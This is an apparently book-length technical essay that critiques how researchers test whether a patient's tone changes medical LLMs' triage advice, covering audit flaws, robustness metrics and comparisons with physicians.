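Singh and colleagues' benchmark, which retells 1,000 exam cases in three voices, has one of the most thorough audits so far. A separate model, which was not given the instructions for the retellings, listed every fact in the original, looked for each one in the retelling, and passed or failed the retelling. The researchers regenerated those that failed, and all 3,000 published retellings passed.

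The researchers released only retellings that passed this check, so a perfect score was to be expected. Regenerating the failures also doesn't remove errors that the auditor can't detect. The auditor checked only for missing facts, so the researchers had three other judges, all Google models, list what the retellings had added. An addition is "relevant" if it could change the diagnosis or treatment.

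| | Clinical voice | Money worries | Cultural voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length in words (original: 137) | 117 | 261 | 301 |
| Gives the age in figures | 99.9% | 50.7% | 52.1% |
| Relevant addition, according to Gemini 3.8 Flash | 22.6% | 85.9% | 79.3% |
| Relevant addition, according to Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.5% | 94.2% | 90.9% |
| Relevant addition, according to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 61.1% | 91.2% | 82.3% |
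| Includes the whole original word for word | 0.2% | 8.4% | 5.1% |

All three judges found far more additions in the two patient voices than in the clinical voice, but their figures for the clinical voice range from 23% to 61%. By Gemini 3.1 Pro's count, only 8 of the 1,000 cases had no relevant addition in either patient voice. According to the auditor, all three versions keep the original's facts, but because of the additions they do not contain the same facts as each other. The exact share with additions is unknown, since nobody checked the judges' lists against a clinician's and models from one company may share blind spots.

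Some retellings without the age in digits still give it in words, and "fifty-three" is as good as "53". Others only hint at the age, which can matter when the same symptoms suggest different illnesses at 25 and 70. The last row of the table shows a flaw in the audit. In 116 cases the model pasted the original in after its own story. These cases pass the audit whatever the story leaves out, because the original contains all the facts.

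One printed case, about a shopkeeper with dementia, is detailed enough to check by hand. The correct answer is frontotemporal dementia, which the exam calls Pick's disease. The column for money worries covers only the story, not the original that the model pasted in after the story.

| Original | Clinical voice | Money worries | Cultural voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| His son brings him in | Omitted | Kept | Kept |
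| He is 53 | Kept | Omitted | Kept, in words |
| He forgets things | Only "cognitive decline" | Kept | Only vague images of a failing mind |
| He accused a customer of black magic | Kept, as "paranoid ideation" | Kept, but he knows it "sounds crazy" | Kept, but he blames a moment of "such confusion" |
| Not in the original | "Social disinhibition", "executive dysfunction" | Heavy coffee drinking, delay because of cost | Fasting, no chest pressure or breathlessness |

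Several of these changes affect the diagnosis. Doctors use the terms "social disinhibition" and "executive dysfunction" to describe frontotemporal dementia, so the clinical version makes the diagnosis easier for the model. People with this disease typically lose insight into their own behaviour, but the man with money worries knows that he has been acting strangely and is scared by it. Any first-person retelling of this illness risks giving the patient insight that he would typically have lost.

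The cultural version's moment of confusion is also clinical evidence, because confusion that comes and goes is a core feature of Lewy body dementia, one of the wrong options. Most of the models chose that option for both patient voices. Singh and colleagues think the models misread the man's statement that he does not see "phantoms or spirits" as a sign of hallucinations. That may be right, but the added confusion and the unusual self-awareness were better reasons for the models to reject the correct answer.

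### Why 900 clean ratings prove little

The three physicians who scored the retellings for realism also looked for omitted or altered facts. In 900 ratings, they flagged none.

Ratings are reliable if they reflect real differences between the texts, so that another group of raters would sort the texts in much the same way. Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of this, is 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the disagreement observed between raters and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. If every rating is the same, both quantities are zero and alpha is undefined. Even apart from the formula, identical ratings can't show reliability, because three careful doctors reading 300 faultless texts would give the same 900 ratings as three people who ticked every box without reading. Singh and colleagues rightly call the result a screening result and do not claim that it shows reliability.

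The physicians found no errors in 300 texts, which would suggest that fewer than about 1% of retellings are faulty if the physicians noticed every error. But nobody tested whether they would, and one of them gave every text full marks for realism, which is a reason to doubt it.

Romanou and colleagues faced a milder form of this problem. People rated their paraphrases from 1 to 5, and about 98% of the scores were 4 or 5. The team had mixed in deliberately bad paraphrases, about 5% of the total, to check that the raters used the whole scale consistently. The physicians' 900 ratings would have been far more informative if a few of the retellings had contained a changed duration or a missing symptom.

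### Different settings for different voices

Singh and colleagues also used different temperatures, generating the clinical voice at 0.25 and both patient voices at 0.90. Temperature controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words. At a low temperature, the model nearly always picks the most likely next word, and it picks unusual words more often as the temperature rises.

This difference in temperature is a confound, because a higher temperature could by itself produce more invented details and odder phrasing. No clinical retelling used 0.90 and no patient retelling used 0.25, so the data cannot separate the effect of voice from the effect of temperature. The clinical voice is also in the third person, while the patient voices are in the first. The researchers therefore attribute the loss of accuracy to these particular retellings and not to voice alone. They say the missing control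 is a neutral paraphrase of each case, generated at 0.90 and matched in length.

### A procedure for evaluators

An evaluator could avoid most of these problems by working in this order:

1. List every fact in the original, including symptoms the patient denies. Record how certain, how severe and how long-lasting each one is, and mark the facts that decide the answer.
2. Ask a clinician whether fear, dread or confusion could be a finding in this case. If so, drop the case from the tone test. Otherwise, state in the edited message what the patient is afraid of.
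3. Generate every version with the same model and temperature, in the same grammatical person and at a similar length, and include a neutral paraphrase. Keep hedges and intensifiers away from the deciding facts.
4. Have a judge from a different company's model family compare the versions in both directions, with emotions counted as facts.
5. Log every omission, addition and change of certainty, timing or severity, and note whether it could alter the answer to each question in the test. Keep the entries for rejected versions too, so that readers can see how often the editing model failed.
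6. Plant known errors among the texts that the judge and the clinicians check, and publish the share that each of them caught.
7. Ask clinicians to answer the test's own questions about each version, with no clinician seeing both versions of a case. Discard the pair if the right answer has moved.

For the hedged chest message in the previous section, the log would have three entries. "Maybe two days" and "kind of tight" are unlikely to change the advice, but "I think it goes away after about five minutes" might. The evaluator should restore the original wording there and move the hedge to the closing question, as in "Maybe I should see someone?"

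## Measuring whether the answer changes

Once the prompt pairs pass the audit, researchers can use many measures to compare the model's answers, and the same model can look stable on one measure and unstable on another.

An invented set of results shows how they differ. Suppose an evaluator has calm and frightened versions of 100 cases, and the model answers each with either "seek care" or "stay home":

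| | Frightened: seek care | Frightened: stay home | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm: seek care | 40 | 12 | 52 |
| Calm: stay home | 3 | 45 | 48 |
| Total | 43 | 57 | 100 |

The model gives the same answer both times in 85 cases. When the patient sounds frightened, it switches from recommending care to recommending staying home in 12 cases, and makes the opposite switch in 3.

### Accuracy and flips

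The change in accuracy is the share of correct answers on the altered versions minus the share on the originals. Suppose physicians judge that 6 of the 12 patients whose advice changed from care to home needed care, and that 1 of the 3 whose advice changed from home to care needed it. Then 8 answers go from right to wrong and 7 go from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by only one percentage point, although 15 patients got different advice.

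The flip rate counts those 15 patients directly:

Flip rate = (number of cases where *f(s(x))* ≠ *f(x)*) / *n*

Here *n* is the number of cases, so the flip rate is 15%. The rate doesn't depend on which answers are correct, so it doesn't show whether the changes did harm.

Real models' answers can also flip with little change in accuracy. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 2 and Yi models with compressed copies, which store the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Accuracy mostly stayed within two percentage points, while up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Wrong answers changed more often than right ones because the models were less confident in them. On the exam set MMLU, Llama 2 70B's first choice led its second by an average of 0.76 in probability when it was right, but only 0.43 when it was wrong. One kind of compression changed 13.2%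 of its wrong answers and 5.0% of its right ones. Only one of the other three options could correct a wrong answer, but the higher rate of change made up for this, so gains and losses roughly cancelled.

These models are old and compression is not a change of tone, but rewording can have a similar effect. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four systems that answer questions about pathology slides, including SlideChat and Qwen3-VL. Paraphrasing changed between 8% and 23% of their answers but caused no detectable change in accuracy.

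A low flip rate guarantees a small change in accuracy. Park and Lee (2026) prove this in *One Bias Score, Two Factors* for changes in the order of multiple-choice options. The same arithmetic applies to changes in tone, because a case whose answer stays the same is either right both times or wrong both times, so only flips can change accuracy. Across 41 versions of open models and 12 benchmarks, they also found that flip rates fell as accuracy rose (a rank correlation of −0.95). Evaluators who compare two models' flip rates are therefore partly comparing how accurate the models are.

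Researchers also define a flip in different ways. Dutta and colleagues count only changes between right and wrong answers; including changes from one wrong answer to another would have raised their multiple-choice figures by roughly 20 to 40%. *PSF-Med* (2026), a test of models that answer questions about medical images, counts a flip if any of several paraphrases changes the answer. This can inflate the rate considerably. If each paraphrase had an independent 10% chance of changing the answer, five paraphrases would give a flip rate of 41%.

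This probably explains a result in *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026), where a medical image model flipped on 74% of its predictions but was 78.7% accurate. With only two wordings of each yes-or-no question and the same average accuracy, at most 43% of answers could have flipped, because one of the two answers in every flip is wrong. The definition may matter little for ranking models, since *PSF-Med* found the same rankings when it compared the wordings two at a time. But it makes flip rates from different papers hard to compare.

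### Which way the answers move

Let *b* be the number of cases that go from care to home and *c* the number that go from home to care. The net shift is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, which here is 9 points towards staying home. McNemar's test checks whether the flips lean one way more than chance would explain:

McNemar's statistic = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = 9² / 15 = 5.4

Values above 3.84 are significant at the usual 5% level. With only 15 flips, an exact calculation is safer. Fifteen coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 12 to 3 about 3.5% of the time, so the imbalance is still significant.

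Now suppose that 7 cases change from care to home and 8 from home to care. The flip rate is still 15%, but the net shift is only one point, in the opposite direction, and McNemar's statistic drops to 0.07. An evaluator who compared only how often the model recommends care would find almost no difference, even though the advice changed in 15 cases.

McNemar's statistic ignores the cases where the answer doesn't change, so unlike the flip rate, it doesn't show how common changes are. If 12 answers change in one direction and 3 in the other, the statistic is 5.4 whether the evaluator tested 100 cases or 10,000.

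In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina and colleagues use three related rates. The treatment shift rate is the flip rate minus a baseline, which is the flip rate when the original prompt is rerun. If 15 of 100 answers changed after an edit and 10 changed on a rerun, the reported shift would be 5 points. The paper is unclear about the baseline for an extra experiment with randomness switched off. They assume 0% in the text but list 24% in the table. The table's figure for advice to manage at home after the capitals edit is 24.2%, so the effect of capitals is negligible if the baseline is 24% and very large if it is 0%.

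The reduced care rate counts only changes towards less care, and the reduced care errors rate counts only those that the correct answers show to be mistakes:

- Reduced care rate = *b* / *n*
- Reduced care errors rate = (number of cases that go from care to home although the patient needed care) / *m*, where *m* is the number of cases with a known correct answer

In the worked example these are 12% and 6%. The error rate counts the patients most likely to come to harm, whom a change in accuracy can easily hide. In Gourabathina and colleagues' tests of four models (GPT-4, Llama 3 8B and 70B, and Palmyra-Med), some edits added more than five points to the rate of reduced-care errors while overall accuracy held steady, so other answers must have improved by about as much.

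However, the reduced care rate can also rise because the model has become more erratic. Suppose that when the calm prompts are rerun on 100 cases, 5 change from care to home and 5 from home to care. With the frightened prompts, 10 change in each direction. The reduced care rate is five points higher than on the rerun, but as many patients gained care as lost it. To rule this out, evaluators also have to report the increased care rate, *c* / *n*.

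*The Medium is the Message* gives no increased care rate, but its figures allow a rough estimate. When the researchers made messages more "colorful", advice about managing at home changed 12.9 percentage points more often than on a rerun, and reduced care accounted for 6.5 of those points. If both figures are shares of all cases, the other 6.4 points were changes towards more care. The edit would then have made the models less consistent without making them recommend less care overall. For the "uncertain" edit, the same calculation gives 3.0 points of reduced care and 6.8 of increased care.

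This estimate may be wrong, because the figures for clinic visits fit the assumption poorly. Adding stray spaces raised the rate of reduced care by about 4 points but the rate of total shift by only 0.9 points. Either increased care was rarer than on a rerun, or the two rates have different denominators.

Evaluators should also divide the number of changes in each direction by the number of cases that could have changed that way. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) found in *Compared to What?* that Llama 3.1 8B recommended a clinic or emergency visit in 89% of unedited cases. If an edit reversed one in ten of that model's answers at random, about 9 patients in 100 would lose a recommended visit and about 1 would gain one. That difference could look like bias against certain patients even though the edit changed a tenth of the answers both among patients first told to seek care and among those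 first told to stay home. In the worked example, the shares are 12 of 52 (23%) and 3 of 48 (6%), so the answers still shifted more often towards home.

In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina and colleagues plot a harm rate, which includes missed care, against the rate of unnecessary escalation. This design is fairer because it covers errors in both directions. But each rate is calculated for one version at a time, so the rates don't show how many patients' advice changed.

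### Kappa, phi and mutual information

Three other measures summarise how closely the two sets of answers are related. Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of answers that stayed the same, and *p*ₑ is the share that would match if the two sets of answers were unrelated. In the worked example, *p*ₒ = 0.85 and *p*ₑ = 0.52 × 0.43 + 0.48 × 0.57 = 0.497, so kappa is 0.70.

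The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two sets of yes-or-no answers:

φ = (40 × 45 − 12 × 3) / √(52 × 48 × 43 × 57) = 0.71

It is 1 when every answer stays the same, 0 when the sets of answers are unrelated, and negative when the model tends to reverse its answers.

Mutual information measures how much an evaluator learns about the answer to one version from the answer to the other:

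MI = Σ *p(a, b)* ln [*p(a, b)* / (*p(a)* *p(b)*)]

The sum is over the four cells of the table. Here *a* and *b* are the answers to the calm and frightened versions, *p(a, b)* is the share of cases in a cell, and *p(a)* and *p(b)* are the overall shares of each answer. The result for the worked example is 0.29 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

The table below compares the worked example, the balanced version, and a model that outputs "seek care" in 99 of 100 cases and never changes an answer.

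| | 12 to home, 3 to care | 7 to home, 8 to care | 99 "seek care", no flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 15% | 15% | 0% |
| Net shift | 9 points to home | 1 point to care | 0 |
| McNemar's statistic | 5.4 | 0.07 | Undefined |
| Kappa | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1 |
| Phi | 0.71 | 0.70 | 1 |
| Mutual information | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.056 |

Kappa, phi and mutual information barely change when the flips are balanced between the two directions, so none of them shows whether patients lose care. Mutual information also doesn't distinguish agreement from reversal. A model that recommends care for half its patients and then reverses every answer scores 0.69 nats, the same as if it had changed none.

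### Why low mutual information need not mean instability

The last column of the table shows a more serious problem. The perfectly stable model scores 0.056 nats, about a fifth of the score of the model that changes 15 answers. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the answers, which measures how varied they are:

*H* = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the share of "seek care" answers. The limit is 0.69 for an even split and 0.056 for a 99-to-1 split. A low score can therefore mean either that the model is unstable or just that it nearly always gives the same answer.

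*The MedPerturb Dataset* has this problem. The four models almost never recommended managing at home and almost always recommended extra tests or referrals, so Gourabathina and colleagues used mutual information to look for changes that the averages might hide. The medical students had higher mutual information than the models, and the researchers concluded that the students' decisions were more stable. But the students also recommended managing at home about 37 percentage points more often, so their answers varied more, which made a higher score possible.

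Suppose the students recommended home care for 40% of patients and a model did so for 2%. If neither ever changed an answer, the mutual information would be 0.67 for the students and 0.10 for the model. The students may well have been more stable, but mutual information can't show that. In a different experiment in the same paper, which turned cases into conversations and summaries, the researchers reported "percent change", which is the flip rate. Reporting it for the tone edits too would have made that comparison much easier to interpret.

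Dividing mutual information by its limit helps, because the model with 99 identical answers then scores 100% and the worked example about 42%. Kappa and phi already give the stable model a perfect score, but when one answer is so rare, a small change can lower them sharply. If the model's only "stay home" answer moved from one patient to another, 98 of 100 answers would be unchanged, yet both measures would fall from 1 to −0.01. If the model always said "seek care", both would be undefined.

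The flip rate does not break down in this way, but it makes models that give nearly everyone the same answer look more robust than they are. Evaluators should therefore publish the share of each answer or, preferably, the full table of four counts. Readers can use the table to calculate every measure described so far, except those that require knowing the correct answers.

### Changes in probability

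A model can become less sure of its advice without changing it. To detect this, evaluators compare the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible answer. Let *P(k)* be the probability of answer *k* for the original version and *Q(k)* its probability for the altered one. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is:

KL(*P*‖*Q*) = Σ *P(k)* ln [*P(k)* / *Q(k)*]

It is zero when the probabilities are identical and has no upper limit. It also depends on which version comes first. The Jensen-Shannon divergence removes this asymmetry by comparing both versions with their average, *M*:

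JSD = ½ KL(*P*‖*M*) + ½ KL(*Q*‖*M*)

Its maximum is 1 with base-2 logarithms and 0.69 with natural ones.

These divergences can rank two cases in the opposite order to the flip rate. If the probability of "seek care" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the answer stays the same and the KL divergence is 0.051. If it falls from 0.52 to 0.48, the answer flips and the patient gets different advice, but the divergence is only 0.003, about a sixteenth as large.

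Divergences and flips correlate much more strongly over whole test sets. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* reports a rank correlation of 0.98 between them on MMLU. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) finds that flips grow roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, so halving the flips would require cutting the divergence to about a quarter.

Divergences have the advantage of detecting small effects. Yang and colleagues simulated edits of known strength by adding random noise to the real outputs of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. The Jensen-Shannon divergence reliably detected edits of moderate strength that the flip rate, phi and mutual information mostly missed. On the question about tests and referrals, where the 8B model said "yes" in 99 of 100 cases, phi and mutual information never detected an edit. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the measures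 based on answers, because the simulation drew each answer at random from the model's probabilities, which added noise that the divergences avoided.

Neither divergence shows which way the advice moved, so Yang and colleagues also estimate the average change in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. They asked Qwen3-32B whether the person in each of a set of short biographies was a professor or a nurse. Changing the gender to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. The flip rate was only 0.7 percentage points higher than for a paraphrase of similar size, because the model usually gave its answer such a high probability that this shift couldn't change it. A tone test could measure the average change in the log-odds of "seek care", which would show a consistent shift towards advising patients to stay home even if the advice changed for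 few of them.

### Sorting the cases

All these measures leave out whether the model knew the right answer. Choudhury and Saha (2026), in *SDoH-Aware Narrative Anchoring Bias in Medical LLMs for Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support*, deal with this by sorting cases into four groups:

- **Stable correct:** the model answers every version correctly.
- **Stable wrong:** the model gives the same wrong answer to every version.
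- **Style-sensitive:** the model answers at least one version correctly and at least one wrongly.
- **Unstable wrong:** the model's answers differ between versions, but all are wrong.

They gave 300 multiple-choice exam cases, each told in three voices, to three sizes of Qwen2.5. These are the results without worked examples in the prompt:

| Model | Stable correct | Stable wrong | Style-sensitive | Unstable wrong |
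|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 19.7% | 27.3% | 36.7% | 16.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27.3% | 18.0% | 42.3% | 12.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40.3% | 17.0% | 32.0% | 10.7% |

Adding the two stable groups gives a model's consistency, which is 47.0% for the smallest model and 45.3% for the middle one. The smallest model scores slightly higher only because it repeats the same mistake more often, and its accuracy is ten points lower. Ok and colleagues saw a related effect when they combined a model's answers over different option orders. The flip rate fell partly because the model settled on the same wrong option.

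Choudhury and Saha suggest that in a style-sensitive case the model had enough information to answer correctly but got the answer wrong when the voice changed. Guessing could also produce this result. With three versions of a case, a program that guessed at random among four options would be right at least once and wrong at least once 56% of the time. These small models were better than random, but some of their style-sensitive cases are probably lucky guesses. Calling the cases style-sensitive also assumes that style caused the change, when the cause could be an altered fact or the model's sensitivity to any rewording.

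When there are only two possible answers, the unstable wrong group is always empty, because if the model's answers differ, one of them must be right. If 76 of the 85 unchanged answers in the worked example are correct, the model has 76 stable correct cases, 9 stable wrong cases and 15 style-sensitive cases. This breakdown is much more informative than the drop in accuracy from 84% to 83%.

### Black-box models and free-text answers

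Many commercial models return the text of a reply but not the probabilities behind it, so evaluators can't calculate divergence or the change in log-odds directly. They can estimate the probabilities by sending the same prompt repeatedly, but a precise estimate takes many runs. With only 20 runs, probabilities of 0.95 and 0.85 would produce about 19 and 17 "seek care" answers, a difference that chance could easily explain.

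Free-text replies are harder to compare, even when the probabilities are available. The probability of the next word means little when a reply runs to several paragraphs and can give the same advice in many ways. Comparing the wording doesn't work either, because almost every pair of replies would count as different. Evaluators must first assign each reply to a category, usually with a second model, and can then use the flip rate and the other measures based on answers. Assigning a reply to the wrong category may create a false flip or hide a real one.

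Studies differ in how they score replies that fit no category. *PSF-Med* excluded refusals and answers such as "possibly" or "cannot determine", while Choudhury and Saha counted answers without a valid option as wrong. Excluding such replies is risky in a test of tone, because a patient's hedging might be what makes the model hedge. It would be better to treat "no clear answer" as a separate category and count changes to and from it.

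The categories must also be fine enough to capture changes that matter. Suppose a calm patient and a frightened patient both report chest tightness that has lasted an hour, and the model tells the calm one to call an ambulance and the frightened one to book an appointment. An evaluator who records both replies as "seek care" will count no change, although the frightened patient has received dangerous advice.

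## How tone changes triage advice, and how physicians compare

Three linked studies from MIT provide most of the evidence on whether a patient's tone changes triage advice. All three used the same questions about managing at home, visits, and tests or referrals, but the rest of the design changed from study to study:

| | *The Medium is the Message* (2025) | *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) | *Sense and Sensitivity* (September 2026) |
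|---|---|---|---|
| Cases with tone edits | 61 cancer cases, 147 Reddit posts | 50 cancer cases, 50 Reddit posts | 100 cancer cases, 195 Reddit posts |
| Models tested | GPT-4, Llama 3 8B and 70B, Palmyra-Med 20B | GPT-4, Llama 3 8B and 70B, Palmyra-Med 70B | GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1-32B, MedGemma-27B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5-32B |
| Model that wrote the tone edits | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o |
| Form of answer | Free text | Yes or no, one question at a time | Yes or no, three questions at once |
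| People compared | None read the edited versions | 36 medical students | Ten physicians |

### Changed advice and lost care

In *The Medium is the Message*, the researchers told each model to answer as a primary care physician or an oncologist, and to ask for more information if it needed any. They ran every prompt three times at a temperature of 0.7, so the replies depended a fair amount on chance. Llama 3 8B extracted the answers from the replies and was also one of the models tested.

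The table shows the results for the two tone edits, averaged over the four models. The figures are percentage points above the rate on a rerun of the original prompt.

| Edit and question | Advice changed | Changed to less care | Changed to less care by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful: manage at home | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Colourful: visit | 5.4 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Colourful: tests and referrals | 6.9 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
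| Uncertain: manage at home | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Uncertain: visit | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Uncertain: tests and referrals | 1.5 | −0.6 | 0.7 |

The last column covers only the cases with clinicians' answers, about 80% of the cancer cases and 60% of the Reddit posts. This is probably why its values are sometimes higher than those in the column before it.

Colourful language caused the largest shift of the nine edits in the study, 12.9 points, but only 6.5 of those points were changes towards managing at home. MIT News reported "a 7 to 9 percent increase in self-management suggestions" for all nine edits, but the paper gives that range for advice that changed in either direction. For changes towards managing at home, the paper gives a figure of about 5 points, while the nine values in its table average 3.8.

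Even the smaller figure isn't a net rise, since by the rough estimate in the previous section the colourful edit moved about as many patients towards more care as towards less. The study mainly shows that these four models gave dramatic patients less consistent advice, whereas a reader of the press account would conclude that chatbots tell such patients to stay home. The researchers partly agree, since in their discussion they attribute the results to general brittleness and disclaim "consistent or directional effects", but in their abstract they warn of edits that "reduce care allocation".

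It is also unclear whether colourful language is the most disruptive edit. In the extra experiment with randomness switched off, it changed 25.5% of answers to the self-care question, ranking fourth of nine, while swapping the patient's gender changed 32.5%. The paper also found that accuracy fell by about 7 points in simulated conversations, but the researchers did not test colourful or uncertain wording in that experiment.

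### Medical students and four models

*The MedPerturb Dataset* added a comparison with 36 medical students, most of them in their third or fourth year. Three students answered the questions for each version of a case, and no student saw two versions of the same case. Gourabathina and colleagues used mutual information to conclude that edits to gender and style influenced the models more than the students. This measure tends to be higher for whichever group gives more varied answers.

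A table in the paper's appendix points the other way. It shows how often the students' majority answer matched the models' majority answer:

| | Original | Colourful |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer cases: manage at home | 38% | 94% |
| Cancer cases: visit | 82% | 92% |
| Cancer cases: tests and referrals | 68% | 98% |
| Reddit posts: manage at home | 54% | 84% |
| Reddit posts: visit | 70% | 92% |
| Reddit posts: tests and referrals | 52% | 84% |

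A rise in agreement from 38% to 94% over 50 cancer cases means that either the students or the models changed their answer in at least 28 cases. Most of the models almost never recommended managing at home in any version, so the students must have made most of the changes. If the models' majority never recommended managing at home, the students' majority went from recommending it in 31 of the 50 cases to recommending it in 3. That is a large shift for a group that the paper describes as mostly consistent.

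The students may have been right to change their advice, because the edits in this dataset altered more than tone. The average Reddit post grew from 164 words to 237 in the colourful version and 264 in the uncertain one. In one cancer case, a woman on chemotherapy nearly fainted getting out of bed and asks what she can do to feel better. In the colourful version, she also asks whether she should go to the emergency room. In the uncertain version, she is unsure whether she nearly fainted, suggests low blood pressure as a cause and asks about drinking some water.

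Yang and colleagues have since reanalysed the models' answers, as the next section explains. The students' answers also deserve reanalysis, particularly because people were clearly less consistent than models in another part of the study. When the researchers turned exam cases into simulated conversations or summaries, the students' advice on self-care and tests changed about 20 percentage points more often than the models' did.

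### Ten physicians and a ten-point fall

*Sense and Sensitivity* replaced the students with ten physicians with an average of 12 years' experience. Seven worked in the United States, and most of the ten were in family or internal medicine. The benchmark has 6,232 scenarios, each a version of one of 1,954 cases. The cases come from four datasets: the Reddit posts, the cancer cases, a set of short cases used to test clinical judgement, and a large set of exam and dermatology questions. Only the Reddit posts and cancer cases contain a patient's own words, so only 590 scenarios have a tone edit.

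The physicians read 2,454 of the scenarios, with three physicians for each. The correct answer for a case was the majority vote of the three who read the unedited version. The models answered each scenario three times, and the researchers took the majority answer.

Gourabathina and colleagues divide the models' mistakes into two kinds. The harm rate mainly measures missed care, such as telling a patient to stay home when most of the physicians wanted a visit. The overburden rate measures unnecessary care, such as recommending a visit or blood test that the physicians thought pointless. The two rates are only informative together, because a model that sent everyone to the clinic would never miss a needed visit.

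Physicians scored low on both rates. Most models recommended more unnecessary care than the physicians did, and the edits often made this worse. Qwen2.5 recommended less unnecessary care than several other models on the self-care question, but it did much more harm after some edits. DeepSeek-R1 often scored high on both rates for visits and tests.

Even on unedited cases, the models differ widely in how often they recommend unnecessary visits. The appendix reports accuracy and balanced accuracy, which is the average of a model's accuracy on patients who need care and its accuracy on those who don't. We can use both to roughly estimate the rate of unnecessary visits, assuming that about 85% of the patients needed one. Llama 3.3 would have recommended a visit to around 60% of the patients who didn't need one, compared with around 10% for the physicians and around 6% for GPT-4o.

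GPT-4o also had the highest overall accuracy on the unedited cases, 91.7% against the physicians' 90.5%. The paper reports that GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10.1 points under colourful tone, while the physicians' accuracy changed much less. That drop can't be subtracted from 91.7%, because the 91.7% pools all four datasets and the tone edits cover only two of them. Those two include the Reddit posts, which were the hardest cases for both the physicians and GPT-4o.

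The mismatch turns out to matter less than it might. The appendix's pooled tables imply a fall of 11.8 points for GPT-4o. Comparing each dataset with its own baseline gives these results:

| Accuracy | Original | Colourful | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Reddit posts | 89.9% | 79.8% | 81.6% |
| GPT-4o, cancer cases | 90.8% | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| Physicians, Reddit posts | 88.1% | 83.1% | 85.2% |
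| Physicians, cancer cases | 89.9% | 85.0% | 88.6% |

GPT-4o still lost about 10 points under colourful tone, so pooling alone does not explain a drop of that size. But the physicians lost about 5 points on the same cases, which is hard to reconcile with MIT News' earlier report that such edits do not affect clinicians' accuracy.

Part of the physicians' drop probably comes from the scoring. The physicians who answered the unedited version helped set the answer they were scored against, while the three others who answered the edited version did not. If every physician independently gave the more common answer 90% of the time, they would match the majority 91% of the time when their own vote counted towards it and 88% when it did not. The scoring could therefore produce a drop of about 3 points even if tone had no effect.

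The scoring may also penalize models unfairly. If an edit changes the case enough for physicians to give different advice, a model that changes its advice in the same way loses marks, because the answer key is still based on the original version.

### Cases where the physicians' advice held

To deal with this, Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis using only cases in which the physicians' majority gave the same answer to both versions. They also recalculated each baseline on exactly those cases. The paper's main table averages the results over two gender edits and two tone edits, but the appendix gives enough detail to separate them. The figures below are changes in accuracy in percentage points, averaged over the three questions:

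| | Gender edits | Colourful | Uncertain | All four edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.3 | +0.9 | +1.8 | +0.8 |
| GPT-4o | −1.8 | −5.4 | −5.4 | −3.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.9 | −13.7 | −13.4 | −14.2 |
| MedGemma-27B | −3.1 | −0.3 | +1.3 | −1.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.0 | −3.9 | −5.9 | −3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −10.4 | −14.8 | −16.2 | −13.0 |

Colourful tone lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by about half the 10.1 points reported in the main text, but this was still three times the fall under the gender edits. Averaging over all four edits therefore understates the effect of tone on this model. Accuracy fell most on the visit question, by 8.1 points with colourful tone and 9.4 with uncertain tone. Each comparison covers about 200 cases, so the net loss is 16 to 19 correct answers.

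DeepSeek-R1 lost about 14 points regardless of the edit. Its results are poor evidence about tone because they seem to have changed with almost any edit to the text. The study has no neutral paraphrase to show how much accuracy a model loses when the case is reworded without changing its tone. The researchers call the remaining falls a conservative lower bound on sensitivity to surface features. That may be fair for surface features in general, but the falls aren't a lower bound on the effect of tone.

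MedGemma appears the most robust, but its stability is not very impressive because it had the lowest accuracy on the unedited cases, at 74.2%. A program that always gave the most common answer would have scored about 84 or 85%.

The selection of cases almost guarantees the physicians' result in this table. In every case that remained, at least two of the three physicians answered the original correctly, and at least two gave the same answer to the edited version, so their average accuracy could hardly have fallen far. The models' accuracy could have fallen further, because the researchers did not select cases by the models' answers. The table is good evidence that some models changed their advice when a panel of physicians would not have, but it is not a fair comparison of models and physicians. That would require one panel to select the cases and a different panel to provide the physicians'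 scores.

### Comparing people who see only one version

In both human comparisons, nobody read two versions of the same case. This is sensible, because a physician who saw the calm and the frightened patient one after the other might notice the edit and repeat the first answer. But it means the study compares one group of physicians reading the original with another group reading the edited version, while each model answers both.

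Comparing groups of physicians can still show whether tone changes their decisions on average, as the 1993 trial with the actress did, but not how many individual physicians would have changed their minds. When two panels disagree, the cause might be the tone or differences between the physicians.

The numbers in *Sense and Sensitivity* show how much this matters. Physicians read tone edits of 223 cases, and the number that survived the selection reveals how often their majority changed:

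| Physicians' majority changed | Colourful | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Manage at home | 59 of 223 (26%) | 51 of 223 (23%) |
| Visit | 26 of 223 (12%) | 21 of 223 (9%) |
| Tests and referrals | 32 of 223 (14%) | 30 of 223 (13%) |

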